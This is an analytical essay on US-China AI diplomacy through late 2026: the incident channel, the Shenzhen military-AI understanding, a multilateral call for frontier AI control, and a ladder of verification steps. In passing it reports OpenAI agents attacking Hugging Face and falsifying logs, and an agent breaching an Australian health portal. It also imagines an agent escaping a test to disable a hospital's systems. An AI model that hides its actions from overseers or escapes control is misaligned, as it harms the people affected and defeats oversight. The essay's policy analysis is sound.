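American and Chinese officials held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI near San Francisco in 2023. A large American delegation went to Geneva in 2024 to continue them. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry and soon turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser at the time, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". The suspicion was understandable, because the United States had begun restricting chip sales to China less than two years before the Geneva talks.

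Sullivan also thinks that Beijing cared more about using AI in its economy than about building the most general models, which made loss of control seem remote. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China was as uninterested as it claimed and thinks it had fallen behind. Negotiators might change Beijing's mind with evidence if it did not see the danger, but if it was hiding its interest, it would be waiting for a better offer.

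In November 2024 Biden and Xi reached an understanding in Peru. The Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The governments' accounts were narrower. They affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which would still allow AI elsewhere in the command system, such as in early warning. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but he says it didn't seem particularly interested.

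Anthropic's Mythos changed that in the spring of 2026. American officials told the newspaper that the model's ability to break into computer systems had alarmed both capitals and led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Remler said many Chinese technologists admired Mythos "to the point of despair". In May, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing.

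The American lead probably helped here, because Chinese officials had called the danger theoretical before an American model made it look real. But the lead also gave Washington more to lose from an agreement. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said at the time that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race.

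Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng prepared the next step in New York in September. They talked for about eight hours, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the AI talks were part of consultations on trade and the economy. Combining the subjects lets negotiators offer chips or tariff cuts in exchange for restraint, but a trade quarrel could also stop the talks on AI.

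Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and each government published a short text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In them, the governments establish a dialogue on risks and benefits, promise another exchange by or in November, and provide for a channel to communicate about incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text refers to AI. According to The Tribune, the White House recorded that the two leaders had agreed to use the American term, but the Chinese text shows no sign of such an agreement.

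Shortly before the next summit, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted them to share ways of keeping people in control of the technology. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

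No written statement from the Shenzhen talks included that agreement, according to VOA. Bessent's wording was also ambiguous. He said people should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, then that AI should not act on its own in "major" military actions. The first rule would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

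China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, saying Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (reported by Rediff, 2026). That is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't confirm a rule about military decisions. The two governments had made a firmer commitment in 2024, when both published the same narrow sentence about nuclear weapons.

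Trump made a broader claim. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations and would work on them together. He did not say what the regulations would require.

The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. There seems to be no public account of that meeting, so it is unclear whether it happened. The tone was hostile in early December, when a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of creating a "technological iron curtain" with its export controls, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

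| Date | What the two sides agreed | Where it is recorded | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' published accounts | Any way to check |
| September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Both governments' published texts | A definition of an incident, staff and procedures |
| 19 November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's television interview | A text, a definition of a major action, and any way to check |
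| 19 November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" and moderate regulation | Trump's remarks afterwards | Any content |
| 27 November 2026 | A further round of the dialogue | A press report published beforehand | Confirmation that it took place |

### Whether the incident channel works

There is no public sign that the incident channel works yet. On 17 November, two months after the governments agreed to create it, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel needs staff and procedures as well as contact details, though the governments may have settled some of this in private.

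If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, the company would have to notice and tell the American government. Officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report, and give their Chinese counterparts enough detail to stop the agent. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would therefore need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, an agreed threshold for reporting, and probably some dedicated technical staff.

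Each of these steps could fail. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so a company may not learn what happened in time to warn anyone. A government may not want to admit that one of its companies caused the damage. The receiving government may not believe it was an accident, particularly if the two countries are already in a crisis. Triolo adds that the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

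*The Tribune* compares the channel with the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, when both sides knew what a nuclear incident was. There is no such shared understanding of what an AI incident is. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and the two would call for very different responses.

Liu Chong, a Chinese security scholar, has proposed that the two countries develop a shared vocabulary for AI risks. They would need one to set a threshold for reporting incidents. For example, they would have to settle whether an agent has "escaped" if it uses an outside website without permission but does no damage. They could do this without revealing how anyone trains a model or weakening either side's position in the race.

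A private channel between the United States and China would leave out other countries that AI incidents affect. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and that channel would not have required anyone to warn Australia.

### What other governments asked for

Australia's prime minister was one of 22 signatories of a broader proposal on 21 September. The Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched it during the United Nations General Assembly. The text is in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

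The signatories want AI companies to test their models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

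Such a body could have some of the powers of an international authority, because verification might involve inspection. But the signatories do not ask for it to have the power to license, limit or own anything. If a model crossed a threshold, the body would call a meeting. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the declaration does not explicitly ask for a slowdown. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the declaration is not binding, sets no technical thresholds and creates no agency.

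The signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission.

| Region | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Europe | Norway, Finland (president and prime minister), Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain, the European Commission |
| Asia, the Middle East and Oceania | Australia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
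| North America | Canada |

The United States and China, which produce the best models, did not sign, so an institution formed by the signatories alone would have few frontier training runs to verify. Britain, France, Japan, India and South Korea did not sign either. The signatories also have only part of the chip supply chain, since the Netherlands signed but South Korea did not, and Taiwan is not a UN member.

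Some governments outside the declaration may still support parts of it. On 12 November, Britain and Norway published the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers security and international governance. It is only a statement of intent, but it connects Britain with one of the two governments that launched the declaration. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have signed both this declaration and the one by Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, so a government doesn't have to choose between them.

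UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the proposal, and its supporters could start from an existing body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* describes Yoshua Bengio as a co-chair of the panel. The panel could advise on which capabilities should count as thresholds, and it would not need access to anyone's secrets to do so. Verification would require a different kind of body, and the leading powers would have to give it access.

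*The Tribune* warns that Washington and Beijing may define "incident" and "capability threshold" between themselves and present the result to everyone else. It argues that India should influence these definitions now. That is sensible advice for any country in India's position, since definitions are hard to reopen later. But the two leading powers can probably agree faster alone, and a threshold that neither accepted would not affect the models that worry people most. It would make sense for them to write the first definitions and publish them for other governments to use.

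### Politics at home

Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. That seems to rule out the UN institution, at least while he is president. His remarks after Shenzhen show that he objects less to arrangements with Xi. But he told Fox News that he would not accept regulation that destroyed trillions of dollars of value, and the day after the summit he repeated that whoever wins the AI race wins. His statements are consistent with an agreement that costs American companies little, but hard to reconcile with a cap on training.

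Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that his Treasury Department and the National Security Council also directed and wrote the Commerce Department's November rule restricting remote access to chips. Commerce announced the rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Having one official responsible for both the talks and the chip controls could make it easier to trade looser controls for Chinese restraint. So far, though, the arrangement fits the suspicion Chinese officials voiced in Geneva. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese models were dangerous and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

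Other Americans want much more restraint. In a post, Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, who warned against handing society over to AI. The idea has reached Congress, but one representative is far from a majority. Even if Congress passed a ban, it would bind only American developers unless China did the same.

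Employees of AI companies have put pressure on the industry with a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Their views carry weight because few people can do frontier research, so companies can't easily replace them. The employees can make it harder for an American company to ignore the danger, but they have no similar influence in Beijing, and an official who fears losing the lead will ask what happens there.

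Congress could also make the Shenzhen understanding more credible by passing two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human accountability and judgment in the American military's use of AI. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. This does not necessarily conflict with the bills, since the command could still require human approval. But a Chinese official would learn more from the command's operating rules than from Bessent's interview.

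The Chinese debate is harder to follow from outside China. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the US-China dialogue should next take up what developers must do before releasing a system, which is close to what Bessent proposed. Beijing has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack. The proposal may be partly retaliation, but Chinese officials would have to define what counts as a model that can hack, and the incident channel needs similar definitions.

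Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Even Plan A expects governments not to adopt its proposal. One of its estimates gives the proposal a 3 to 15% chance, slightly below the 5 to 20% it gives for something like it happening. Both ranges are informed guesses. The smaller steps have better odds because they don't require either government to give up its place in the race.

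### A ladder of first steps

Governments can announce a step without taking it, as the incident channel shows. The table therefore lists evidence that would be hard to produce without real cooperation.

| Step | Evidence that governments had taken it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Each side names an office and a threshold, then one warns the other about a failure of its own country's model | Agreed in principle |
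| Shared tests | Testers from both countries run the same tests on the same American and Chinese models and compare results | Bessent expects an exchange of methods |
| Joint verification research | Engineers from both countries build a monitoring device and report how they tried to defeat it | No public commitment |
| Chip declarations | The governments exchange lists of data centres that include sites or chips the other did not know about | No public commitment |
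| Inspections | Inspectors enter a working data centre in the other country and later return at short notice | No public commitment |
| Limits | A company cancels or shrinks a training run because of an agreed rule, and the other country can confirm it | No public commitment |

A government's warning about a model from its own country would be good evidence that the channel works, because the government would gain little by inventing an embarrassing incident. Tests would show only that messages get through. Both governments could have reasons to keep a real warning secret, so the public might never hear about it. They could still publish the number of warnings each year without the details.

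Shared testing would require more concessions from the United States than from China. American testers can already download open Chinese models and run them on their own servers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but Chinese testers can't do the same with the best American models because their developers keep the weights private. The US government could let Chinese testers send questions to a model on an American server, but the answers might help a Chinese company train a competitor. The two sides could begin with older models and a small set of tests, and exchange only the scores.

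Joint verification research takes the longest, so governments should start it without waiting for the earlier steps to succeed. Engineers could work on chips that both countries already have, in a data centre that holds no company's secrets. If Chinese engineers tried and failed to fool an American monitoring device, and American engineers tried and failed to use it to steal the data it was guarding, each government would have important evidence that it could trust the device without relying on the other's word.

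Chip declarations are the first step that could immediately put China at a disadvantage. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a congressional hearing in December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips. A complete Chinese declaration would expose any smuggled chips, so Beijing would probably want an amnesty first. The Los Angeles Times warns that China might claim to be behind to win concessions, as it says happened in earlier American–Chinese diplomacy. Declarations that inspectors could check would make it harder for China to exaggerate how far behind it is.

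The right to inspect would be weaker evidence than an inspection, since members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have never used theirs. A first visit to an AI data centre could be a carefully prepared tour, so a return visit would matter more. Inspectors would need to choose the time and see enough to tell whether the chips were doing what their owner had declared.

A signed limit on training would prove little if no company had wanted to exceed it. A cancelled training run would not by itself show that the limit worked, because companies also cancel runs over cost, technical trouble or their own safety concerns. The best evidence would be that the limit stopped a run a company had planned and could afford, and that the other country confirmed the chips had not been used for the same work elsewhere.

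One step won't necessarily lead governments to the next. The nuclear understanding of 2024 led to nothing more until Mythos frightened both governments, and Washington and Moscow opened their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. Fear may again do more than patient diplomacy to produce the next agreement. But if it does, governments that have already agreed on definitions and tested a monitoring device could each check whether the other was keeping a promise to stop.
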